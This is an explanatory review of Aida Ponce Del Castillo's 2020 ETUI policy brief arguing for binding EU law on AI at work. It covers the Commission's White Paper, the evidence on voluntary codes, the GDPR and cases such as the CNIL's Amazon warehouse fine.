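# "Labour in the age of AI: why regulation is needed to protect workers", the 2020 ETUI brief by Aida Ponce Del Castillo

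## The brief and the European Commission's plans for AI in February 2020

*Labour in the age of AI*, by Aída Ponce Del Castillo, is a 16-page policy brief about the rules that should govern artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research and training centre in Brussels, published it in February 2020 as number 8 in its Foresight Brief series. That same month, the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its plans for AI in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a step towards the AI Act of 2024. Ponce Del Castillo wrote the brief with those plans in mind and wanted them to include workers.

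Ponce Del Castillo was a senior researcher in the ETUI's Foresight Unit, which focuses on new technologies and adaptation to climate change, and one of the three editors of the series in which the brief appeared. She had written about some of the same issues in a 2017 brief on whether the EU needed a law on robotics and AI and a 2018 brief on AI and the world of work. She later edited the ETUI's book *Artificial intelligence, labour and society* (2024) and wrote a chapter with Simon Taes, *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law*, for Cambridge University Press.

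The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents unions to the EU institutions, set up the ETUI to support its work in social research, union training and workplace health and safety. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, describes the institute as independent, with its own administrative bodies and funding from the EU. According to a notice on its first page, the brief's views are "those of the author(s) alone" and do not necessarily represent those of the ETUI or the members of its general assembly.

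The brief is formally one researcher's argument, and no union has adopted it, but it is close to the ETUC's position. Before the White Paper came out, the ETUC published a statement, *AI - Humans must be in command*, which Ponce Del Castillo cites. The statement called for legally binding ethical principles, "AI literate" workers, and a major role for worker representatives in obtaining explanations of automated decisions. Her brief makes similar demands on all three points and is best read as informed advocacy from the union side.

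### The thesis and the technology

Ponce Del Castillo argues that the EU should govern AI through enforceable law written specifically with workers in mind. She prefers law to ethics guidelines, codes of conduct and standards, and thinks the EU can get there by updating existing legislation. She singles out workers because they are subordinate to their employers, and because an EU eager to win the "AI race" may overlook their rights. She wants unions and employers' organisations to help draft the law, and she does not think it would hold back European industry. In her view, Europe can win the race and stay democratic by regulating in line with its values, but she asserts this more than she defends it.

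Ponce Del Castillo defines AI as "giving machines the ability to interact with their environment and to make ...". The machines do this with varying degrees of autonomy, using data, and in a way that copies human thinking. The definition is loose. She lists machine learning, in which software infers patterns from data, as a separate technology that can accompany AI, while the Commission treats it as a part of AI. Some of her examples don't fit the definition either, since a device that only logs a lorry's position makes no decisions. This looseness would cause trouble in a statute, but it matters less in a policy brief because she is concerned with whatever software workers encounter on the job.

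The brief describes many ways in which workers encounter AI. Uber drivers, Deliveroo riders and lorry drivers work with trackers, nurses with apps and tablets, and technicians alongside robots on a production line. Software decides who should get the next promotion. In the starkest example, Ponce Del Castillo quotes the journalist Colin Lecher, who reported in *The Verge* in 2019 that Amazon's system tracks workers' productivity and "automatically generates warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. The use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to help decide on pay, discipline or dismissal, is usually called algorithmic management, though she does not use the term.

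### Binding rules, voluntary instruments and the GDPR

Codes of conduct, ethics guidelines and standards that no one has a legal duty to follow are voluntary instruments. Suppose a company signs a code of conduct under which a human being reviews every dismissal, and its software then dismisses someone without that review. The worker can cite the code, complain, and perhaps embarrass the company, but no public authority can fine the company for breaking the code, and a court will usually find nothing in it to enforce. The same promise would be binding if it were in a law, because the worker could sue, an inspector could investigate, and the company would risk a penalty.

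EU law has two main kinds of binding rules. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own laws. In the brief's subtitle, "regulation" has its everyday meaning, which covers both.

Collective agreements between unions and employers' organisations are another source of rules. The EU calls these two sides the social partners, and the Commission also consults them on new laws. Ponce Del Castillo wants collective agreements to complement legislation, since negotiators can fit them to a particular sector or company.

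The binding rule most directly relevant to AI at work in 2020 was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including an employee's location records and performance scores. An organisation that handles such data needs a lawful ground and a stated purpose. It must collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and delete them when they are no longer needed, and it is accountable for meeting all these requirements. It must also tell people about automated decision-making when it obtains their data. Only Article 88 of the GDPR deals with employment, and it lets member states adopt more specific rules. Ponce Del Castillo calls the GDPR a useful tool but wants a wider framework around it.

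### From the 2018 strategy to the leaked draft

When Ponce Del Castillo wrote the brief, the Commission had been working on AI policy for almost two years. In April 2018, under President Jean-Claude Juncker, it published a strategy, the Communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe", which promised an ethical and legal framework. The ethical part came first, in April 2019, when a group of experts appointed by the Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. Their seven requirements include transparency and human oversight.

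The European Commission calls these guidelines "non-binding". Over 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist in the second half of 2019. The Commission reported that their feedback revealed a gap in the law, since existing rules reflected some of the requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

Juncker's successor, Ursula von der Leyen, had meanwhile pledged to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. In her mission letters, the written instructions that a Commission president gives each commissioner, she asked Margrethe Vestager, the executive vice-president for digital policy, to develop a European approach to AI that took account of its "human and ethical implications", according to *Von der Leyen's tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019) by the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank.

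Ponce Del Castillo writes that the letters of September 2019 went to Vestager and to Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, but she is mistaken about Breton. In *Lettre de mission*, von der Leyen (2019) wrote on 10 September to Sylvie Goulard, her first choice for the post, and told her to lead the work on "une approche européenne coordonnée en matière d'intelligence artificielle" (a coordinated European approach to AI). The European Parliament rejected Goulard a month later, and Breton received his own letter on 7 November, according to the news bulletin Agence Europe. The mistake does not affect the brief's argument.

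The new Commission took office on 1 December 2019. On 17 January 2020 a draft of its White Paper reached the press. Stolton (2020), in *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'*, a report for the news site Euractiv, counted five options for regulating AI, and Ponce Del Castillo sets out five as well:

1. A voluntary label for developers and users of AI. Developers who met certain conditions could call their products ethical or trustworthy.
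2. Requirements for public administration, together with a temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces.
3. Legally binding requirements for high-risk applications only, in the public and the private sector.
4. Targeted amendments to EU legislation on safety and liability.
5. A system for enforcing the new framework, with national authorities in charge of monitoring.

The Commission preferred a combination of options 3, 4 and 5. In *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, a detailed analysis for the same German think tank, Gasparotti and Harta (2020) counted three options and two supplements that could go with any of them. By their count, the Commission preferred one main option, binding rules for high-risk AI, with both supplements added.

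The preferred package left out the voluntary label, which was encouraging for an opponent of voluntary instruments. But much would depend on the meaning of "high-risk". Under one test in the draft, an application had to belong to a sensitive sector, such as healthcare, transport, police or the judiciary, and also be capable of producing legal effects or pose a risk of injury, death or significant material damage. Employment was not among the draft's examples of sensitive sectors. Nor was retail, so software that decided promotions at a supermarket chain could fall outside the rules. Ponce Del Castillo does not work through such a case, but she remarks in her pages on liability that the line between high and low risk can be relative, "depending on what benefits whom".

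### What changed in the final White Paper

She states that her summary of the options is based on "a leaked version of that document". According to a note under her references, the links were last checked on 17 February 2020, two days before the White Paper came out. Yet she writes in the past tense that the Commission released a document on 19 February, and gives it the draft's title, "Structure for the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence – a European approach". The published paper is titled *On Artificial Intelligence – A European approach to excellence and trust*. Most likely, she or her editors filled in the announced date in advance.

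The leaked draft, from December, was also out of date by the time the brief came out. A newer draft of 21 January had already abandoned Option 2, dropping the moratorium on facial recognition and the special duties for public administrations. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* reported these changes before the White Paper appeared.

The ban had never had strong backing. In the December draft, it would have barred public and private actors from using facial recognition in public spaces for perhaps three to five years, while experts worked out how to assess the technology. Research and security might have been exempt. But the Commission warned in the same draft that a ban "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology" (quoted in Drozdiak, 2020, *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, Bloomberg),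 and preferred to apply existing data protection law in full.

The final White Paper does not propose a ban on facial recognition. Instead, the European Commission promises a Europe-wide debate about which circumstances, "if any", could justify using the technology in public, and about common safeguards. It would always class remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, as high-risk. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, noted in *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* that critics attacked the retreat on the day the White Paper was published.

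The Commission kept the other options in some form. The voluntary label remained for applications below the high-risk threshold, and its requirements would bind any company that chose to use it. The Commission also kept its plans to revise safety and liability law and to build a network of national authorities.

The brief does not mention the passage that matters most for workers. The Commission kept the two-part test for high-risk AI but added exceptions for uses that would count as high-risk in any sector. The first exception covers the use of AI for "recruitment processes as well as in situations impacting workers' rights", which would "always be considered 'high-risk'". The Commission justifies this by the EU's existing law on equality in employment and the significance of such uses for individuals. Neither Ponce Del Castillo nor Gasparotti and Harta report such a clause in the leaked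 draft.

With that clause, the rules would very probably cover the supermarket's promotion software after all. The companies responsible for it would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. The scope of the clause is less clear, because the Commission did not define "situations impacting workers' rights". Elsewhere in the paper, the Commission lists as a risk that employers may use AI "to observe how their employees behave", in breach of data protection and other rules. It also calls the involvement of the social partners "a crucial factor" in a human-centred approach to AI at work.

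None of this was law yet. The Commission offered the employment clause as an example of what "one could think" of, and invited comments on the whole paper until 19 May 2020. Von der Leyen had promised legislation within 100 days but delivered a consultation instead. Still, the Commission had already moved a long way towards Ponce Del Castillo's position in favour of binding rules, at least for high-risk uses. It went further than she did on the form of the law. She expected to protect workers mainly by updating existing legislation, while the Commission concluded that "a new legislation specifically on AI may be needed" as well.

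## Why the brief prefers law to ethics guidelines, codes and standards

Ponce Del Castillo starts from the employment relationship, in which employers already have power over workers. AI adds to that power, often through software that workers cannot see operating. Few people would dispute this, but her case for enforceable law also depends on the claim that voluntary instruments do not work. Her evidence comes mostly from outside the workplace: a survey of AI ethics guidelines, codes on nanotechnology research and online disinformation, and a study of pollution from American chemical plants.

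### Ethics guidelines

Ponce Del Castillo's main source on guidelines is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). The three ETH Zurich researchers gathered documents from four web pages that listed them, from Google searches and from the references in the documents they found. They stopped on 23 April 2019 with 84 texts. Companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and UNI Global Union, a federation of unions, one.

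One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the tags into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
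| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

Solidarity is the principle mentioned least often, although it is the closest to trade unionists' concerns. The few documents that mention it do so mostly in connection with the labour market, for instance to call for a strong social safety net.

The documents also agree less on the other principles than the counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues found that they differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, which issues and actors they apply to, and how to put them into practice. On transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others asked for the limits of the system or the laws that apply to it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. It was also unclear who should enforce ethical oversight,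 or which principle should prevail when two conflict.

Such conflicts are easy to find at work. An employer may need more data about its staff to remove a bias from the software that rates them, but collecting the data intrudes on their privacy. A guideline that endorses both fairness and privacy doesn't settle whether the employer should collect it. Ponce Del Castillo has good reason to call such texts too broad for the day-to-day issues workers face.

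Jobin and colleagues did not study whether guidelines change anyone's conduct. The 84 documents they collected include a House of Lords committee report and a paper by the British data protection authority, as well as the corporate principles of Google and SAP. Only 24 address the issuer's own members, employees or similar groups, and many of the others are not promises that a company could break.

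Ponce Del Castillo also warns of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to look responsible and avoid legislation. She cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the Commission's 52-member expert group. In April 2019 he attacked the group's guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, under the headline "Ethics washing made in Europe". She repeats his objection that trustworthiness is a human quality, so "trustworthy AI" is a confused idea.

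The charge deserves attention because it came from inside the group, but the guidelines were only part of the group's work. In June 2019 the group also issued recommendations on policy and investment, including on regulation. The guidelines may have delayed EU legislation, but they did not prevent it, and the feedback on them helped the Commission make its case for new law.

### Codes of conduct

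A code of conduct is usually more specific than a set of ethical principles, and a company that signs one makes a promise. Ponce Del Castillo objects that companies have little ability to evaluate their own codes, that independent monitoring is lacking, and that breaches carry no explicit sanctions. Citing a law review article by H. Revak, she adds that nobody has successfully sued a private corporation for violating its code.

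Her weakest example is the code for responsible nanotechnology research, which the European Commission adopted in 2008 for member states, employers, research funders and researchers. She relies on an analysis by C. Auplat, who criticised the code in 2012 because it contained principles but no standards of performance, did not address the technology's risks and made no provision for evaluation. Ponce Del Castillo writes that the Commission had not followed it up by 2020. These are serious defects, but nobody can show that the code failed if its effects can't be measured.

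Google, Facebook, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the code of practice on disinformation in October 2018. Its 15 commitments covered matters such as political advertising, fake accounts and data for researchers, and each signatory chose which to accept. Ponce Del Castillo writes that the platforms "failed in detecting threats" and in providing metrics on what they had done.

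The Commission was milder about the first reports, which it published in January 2019. Ó Fathaigh (2019) writes in *European Commission: Reports on the Code of Practice on Disinformation* that the Commission found Google had taken or was taking measures towards all the commitments, and Facebook towards virtually all of them. Its narrower complaints were that some of Google's tools existed in only a few countries, Facebook's work with fact-checkers did not yet cover the whole EU, and Twitter had said too little about how it kept those who spread disinformation from promoting their tweets.

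The complaint about metrics is better supported. When the platforms reported on their progress in January, the Commission replied that they "have not provided enough details", according to the law firm Wiggin's page *European Commission publishes reports by Facebook, Google and Twitter*.

The European Commission published a fuller evaluation, *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), seven months after the brief. Its staff credited the platforms with labelling political advertisements and opening searchable archives of them before the 2019 European elections, which they had never done in the EU before. But the platforms had supplied no data on whether their tools led users to more reliable sources, and they reported on manipulation in global totals, so the effect in the EU could not be judged. In its press release, *Disinformation: EU assesses the Code of Practice* (2020),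 the Commission attributed the shortcomings mainly to the code's "self-regulatory nature", a diagnosis very close to Ponce Del Castillo's.

The signatories adopted a stronger version in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. For *But did they really?* (2024), Mündges and Park led a team that graded the answers in the platforms' first reports under it, 859 pages in all, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The average was 1.9. Google scored 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, and Microsoft 1.9. Twitter scored 1.0 and left the code in May 2023. The five companies left out some of the explanation for 55% of the measures that required it, and some of the figures for 64% of the measures that required them.

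These grades measure how well the companies reported, not how much disinformation they stopped. Google, Meta and Microsoft are also major developers of AI, so their record offers some indirect evidence of how far to trust voluntary promises about AI.

In February 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed integrating the code into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which obliges the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create. Signing the code remains voluntary, but according to the Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), full adherence may now count as an appropriate way of reducing those risks, and independent auditors will check compliance every year.

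This history supports Ponce Del Castillo's view of codes that stand alone. It also suggests that codes can spell out in detail what a general legal duty requires, a use she doesn't consider.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The strongest evidence the brief cites comes from the chemical industry rather than AI. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether a code without penalties changed what companies did. They studied Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association launched in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

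Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used a public register in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. The difference between actual and predicted emissions showed whether a facility was dirtier or cleaner than its peers. They combined these scores for each firm and estimated how fast the firm improved from one year to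 the next:

Improvement = β′x + δ · membership + ε

Here x stands for other characteristics of the firm, such as size, public visibility and existing emissions, and ε for whatever the model leaves unexplained. A positive δ would mean members of Responsible Care improved faster than other firms.

δ was negative and statistically significant, so members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were also more likely to belong to the programme. But when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. They therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it did no good. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

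Critics later pointed out that companies chose whether to join the programme, and those that found it hardest to cut pollution may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, add that the comparison controlling for fixed characteristics depends on the few plants whose membership changed. They tried to correct for self-selection by using features of a firm's other plants, which could affect its decision to join but should not affect pollution at the plant being studied.

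In a draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution intensity among members' plants, and in some versions of the model they found a 7–9% increase in toxic air pollution. Their published 2013 paper, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The size of the effect depends on the method, but neither the draft nor the published paper supports the claim that the code reduced pollution.

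The industry answered the criticism in a statement quoted by The Duke Chronicle (2002), a student newspaper. It said that a "modernized management system" had already replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification.

### From failed codes to enforceable law

King and Lenox left room for remedies other than law. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could rely on a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Those outsiders could be a state authority, but also independent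 certifiers, or journalists and campaigners with access to performance data.

On this evidence, Ponce Del Castillo is right that promises without inspection or penalties protect workers poorly. But her case for legislation also depends on someone enforcing the law, and she does not establish that anyone will. She compares codes as they worked in practice with law as it ought to work. A statute that no inspector has time to apply would share many of the defects she finds in codes. The GDPR was the natural test in 2020 because it was already binding and backed by fines, but she does not describe how authorities had enforced it in workplaces.

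Failure to follow a code can be hard to detect. American law made factories report their emissions, which allowed King and Lenox to show that members lagged behind, but they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Neither they nor Ponce Del Castillo describes a comparable register of the software that employers use to rate or discipline staff. The worker's weak position can also limit what a law achieves, because someone who is afraid to complain under a code may be just as afraid to sue the employer.

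The role for unions that Ponce Del Castillo insists on is the best answer to this problem, though she defends it mainly as a way to rebalance power and improve legislation. Union representatives know the workplace and do not answer to management, so they fit the description of informed outsiders fairly well, provided the law gives them access to the facts.

The research on these codes also did not test any promise to workers about how their employer would treat them. Responsible Care did include a code on employee health and safety, but King and Lenox measured only emissions.

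### Standards for ethics

Ponce Del Castillo treats standards as another form of self-regulation. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the standards association of the IEEE, a professional organisation of engineers, publish specifications that companies can choose to follow. By the time of the brief, the IEEE had set up a programme to certify the ethics of autonomous systems and 14 working groups to develop what it called "human" standards for them.

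Ponce Del Castillo objects to how standards bodies work. They are open mainly to paying members, and taking part requires technical expertise, money and knowledge of the procedures. A small number of people settle the text of a standard by consensus, without a parliamentary vote. She also doubts that anyone can certify ethics or wellbeing as they would a product, or that certifiers should decide which ethical framework a society adopts.

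Ponce Del Castillo would leave the technical aspects of AI to standards. A standard might then specify how to test the accuracy of a face scanner at a factory gate, while legislators would decide whether the employer may scan faces at all. The line is harder to draw in other cases, such as hiring software, where whoever sets the acceptable error rate also decides how many good applicants the software may wrongly reject.

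The EU did not follow this approach in the AI Act. It modelled the Act on its product laws, in which legislators set general requirements and the European standards bodies write the technical detail, as harmonised standards, at the Commission's request. A high-risk system that follows these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, so the standards are formally voluntary, but the presumption gives companies a strong reason to use them.

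Those requirements include human oversight and data quality, which are not purely technical matters. The drafters of a standard may have to decide how much control a recruiter needs over a ranking of applicants, the kind of decision Ponce Del Castillo wanted to reserve for a democratic legislature. AK Europa, which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, welcomes the Act's high-risk category for AI at work but regards the Act as product regulation, and says that regulation through labour law is still missing. Delays in writing the standards were also one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

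### Precaution and innovation

Ponce Del Castillo appeals to the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious possible harm before the science is certain. The principle developed in international environmental law in the 1980s, and the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro formally recognised it in 1992. In EU law, she cites Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the case law of the Court of Justice.

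Ponce Del Castillo contrasts the precautionary principle with the "innovation principle", which the Commission describes as a tool for designing legislation that creates the best possible conditions for innovation. By her account, the European Risk Forum, a lobby platform for the chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel industries, coined the term. In 2013, twelve chief executives asked the presidents of the Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament to adopt the principle. She finds no basis for it in the EU treaties, secondary legislation or case law, or in the constitutional traditions of any member state, though lobbying had brought it into several policy documents. She cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which charges that companies invoke it to weaken precaution and seek deregulation.

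The precautionary principle has a legal status that ethics guidelines lack, but this helps Ponce Del Castillo's case less than she suggests. Article 191 concerns environmental policy, and the European Parliament definition she quotes refers to "an environmental or human health hazard". That covers a robot that might crush a worker's hand. She does not explain how the principle extends to software that ranks people for promotion, which threatens their income, privacy and equal treatment. She hopes the principle will lead to governance through social dialogue, explainable algorithms and innovations that are safe for society, but only the last of these resembles precaution in its usual sense.

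A broader objection is that delay can also do harm. Suppose a device in a lorry's cab warns drivers who are about to fall asleep, but also records their faces throughout the shift. If regulators keep it off the market until its maker proves it harmless, some drivers may die in crashes it would have prevented. If they allow it without conditions, employers gain a new means of surveillance. Both harms are uncertain, and the principle alone is not enough to decide which should count for more.

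This objection is stronger against bans than against conditions, such as a limited trial agreed with the union or a duty to delete the recordings at the end of each shift. Ponce Del Castillo wants precaution to steer innovation and nowhere asks for a general halt to AI at work. Legislators can also address much of what she fears without the precautionary principle. For example, the harm of a dismissal based on a false productivity score is not scientifically uncertain, so they can forbid it on the same grounds as any other unfair dismissal.

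## The seven protections for workers and the laws to be updated

Ponce Del Castillo wants future law on AI to cover seven matters for workers: privacy, surveillance, the purpose of algorithms, the right to an explanation, safety around machines, autonomy and AI literacy. She also wants unions to raise all seven whenever they negotiate over new technology, because she finds that other legal instruments do not fully cover them.

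Some of the seven protections build on rights that workers already had in 2020, while others had very little basis in law. Ponce Del Castillo's example of Amazon's productivity tracking, taken from *The Verge*, is a good test of the difference because a French regulator and France's highest administrative court have since examined how the company monitors its warehouse staff.

### Amazon's scanners in France

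*The Verge* reported on an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where the company said supervisors could override the system. The French case was about monitoring rather than automatic dismissal. Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry a scanner that records each item they store, pick or pack, and the company uses the scans to measure quality, productivity and inactivity. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon tracked 43 quality indicators. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and any interruptions.

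France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected two warehouses in November 2019, three months before the brief came out. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. The CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) lists three indicators that it considered unlawful:

- "Stow Machine Gun" reported an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
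- "Idle time" reported a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" reported interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

Under the GDPR, a company can rely on its "legitimate interest" to process personal data only if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The CNIL decided that these indicators failed that test, since workers might have to justify even a very short pause. It also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed data for 31 days, when supervisors could help or reassign people using real-time data and, for example, weekly totals.

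CPO Magazine reported that Amazon disputed the findings but said it would drop the 1.25-second indicator and raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes. Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million.

PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains that the judges found the first indicator helped catch storage errors and did not dictate how fast anyone worked. They accepted the second because it ignored pauses of less than ten minutes, and the third because it covered only the moments around scheduled breaks, a narrower scope than the CNIL's summary suggests. But the court called it "serious negligence" that Amazon had not shown why it needed all the data for 31 days.

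### Privacy and GDPR Article 88

The first protection concerns what employers do with workers' data. Ponce Del Castillo wants new provisions on workers' access to their "analysed data" and on how employers use, store and share such data outside the employment relationship. Analysed data would include the scores an employer derives from raw records. She also wants unions to advise data protection authorities and encourage them to write guidelines for the workplace.

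Existing law already gave workers considerable protection here. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a warehouse worker can ask for a copy of the personal data Amazon holds, and the limit on excessive data was enough to support a €15 million fine. The Enforcement Tracker database does not list Article 88, the only GDPR article on employment, among those the CNIL applied. But enforcing the general rules was slow, taking four years from the inspection to the fine and another two until the court ruled.

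Ponce Del Castillo argues that Article 88 of the GDPR is too weak for some situations at work. She writes that during the GDPR negotiations it was meant to become a separate law, until the Commission decided against it. She proposes that legislators revise the article, or that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issue guidelines to "enlarge its scope", because employers can now use technology that recognises faces and detects emotions.

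Revision is the better of these two options because the Board can interpret Article 88 but cannot widen it. The Board's guidelines are also not binding, so they are an odd request in a brief that argues against voluntary instruments, although they would at least interpret a law backed by fines. Ponce Del Castillo does not discuss the opinion on data processing at work that the Board's predecessor published in 2017.

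Five years after the brief, legislators had not revised Article 88 and the Board had not issued guidelines on it. The Court of Justice of the EU had done more to define the article. In 2023 it ruled on a dispute in the German state of Hesse, where teachers had to give lessons by live video without being asked for their consent. It held that national rules under Article 88 must contain specific safeguards for employees and cannot simply repeat the GDPR. In December 2024 it ruled in another German case that a company and its works council cannot agree on less protection than the GDPR requires, and that judges may review such agreements in full.

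These rulings give workers a firmer minimum of protection, including in the collective agreements that Ponce Del Castillo favours. But Article 88 still only permits member states to adopt employment rules and doesn't require them to. If a government adopts none, its workers have only the general provisions that the CNIL used against Amazon.

### Surveillance and the two human rights judgments

Ponce Del Castillo asks employers to justify each form of surveillance and discuss it case by case. They should settle what data they may collect, from where and within what limits, including whether they may look at private email or social media. She also wants every country to respect the right to disconnect from work, as France already does.

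As legal support, Ponce Del Castillo cites two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have respected the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned all personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

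In September 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Article 8 had been violated. It held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero. The Romanian judges should have asked whether Bărbulescu had received advance notice of the monitoring, how far it went, what reasons justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

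Ponce Del Castillo writes that the court "ruled against an employer", but it ruled against Romania, for failing to protect the worker. The court did not forbid employers to monitor messages, and a company that gives clear notice, has a good reason and collects little data may well pass its test. The case concerned private conversations, so it does not settle how closely an employer may measure the work itself, as Amazon does with its scanners.

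*Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro*, decided in November 2017, concerned cameras that the dean of the University of Montenegro's mathematics school had installed in lecture theatres to protect people and property and to monitor teaching. The national data protection agency ordered their removal, but when two professors sued for compensation, the domestic courts ruled that a lecture theatre is a public place where private life is not at issue.

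The Strasbourg court disagreed by four votes to three and awarded each professor €1,000. It treated video surveillance at work as a considerable intrusion into private life, even in a lecture theatre. But it found a violation because the cameras were illegal under Montenegro's own data protection law, so it did not have to decide whether they were proportionate. The judgment does not show how the court would rule if a country's law allowed such cameras.

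A third judgment, which Ponce Del Castillo leaves out, went against the workers. In *López Ribalda v. Spain*, in October 2019, the Grand Chamber accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras, pointed at its tills for ten days, because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. Courts have often sided with monitored workers, as she says, but they decide on the facts of each case, usually years later. The Amazon ruling also shows that a regulator and a court can weigh the same ten-minute threshold differently.

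### The purpose of an algorithm

Ponce Del Castillo sees two problems with publishing an algorithm's code, which is what transparency usually means: companies may treat the code as confidential, and reading it often does not reveal what the algorithm is for. Using Uber as an example, she argues that even if the company's algorithms were fair and transparent, its business model "could still treat workers as commodities", without regard for their rights or their need for social protection.

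Suppose Uber published the formula that assigns rides, and an auditor confirmed that it treated all drivers alike. A driver could then check why a ride went to someone else. But all the drivers could still earn less than a decent hourly wage and have no cover when an injury keeps them off the road. Labour and social security law has to ensure decent pay and settle who pays when a driver is injured.

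The Amazon case supports this. The GDPR requires a stated purpose, and the CNIL checked the data against each purpose Amazon gave, from managing stock to weekly appraisals. This made the purpose of the tracking much clearer than publishing the code would have. Yet the CNIL did not question Amazon's high performance targets, and even accepted that they could justify the scanner system. Data protection law restricted how closely Amazon could measure the pace of work without limiting the pace itself.

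Ponce Del Castillo is too dismissive of fairness, though. She calls it little more than "ticking a box" to satisfy an ethical requirement, but discrimination at work is illegal. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's algorithm for booking shifts discriminated against riders by treating all late cancellations and absences alike. The algorithm lowered the ranking of anyone who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time, whether the rider had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. The court awarded €50,000 to the three unions that had brought the case.

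Ponce Del Castillo proposes designing algorithms with their social effects in mind. She says designers should consider whom the software targets, what trade-offs they make between variables such as race, gender or socio-economic status, and how the software reaches its predictions. These are sensible questions, but she does not say who must answer them or cite a law that would require answers.

### The right to explanation

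The fourth protection has a clearer legal basis. When software rates a worker's performance, assigns tasks or builds a profile, Ponce Del Castillo wants the worker to be able to understand the consequences, get an explanation and challenge the decision. She bases this right on Articles 13 to 15 and Recital 71 of the GDPR, and asks for mechanisms that would let workers use it in practice.

Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right. In a 2017 article, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appear only in Recital 71, and recitals are not legally binding. Article 22, the binding provision on automated decisions, lets people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which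 the three scholars read as a general description of the system rather than the reasons for one person's result.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. On that reading, the binding articles do contain a right to explanation, whatever it is called. Ponce Del Castillo assumes the right exists and does not mention the dispute.

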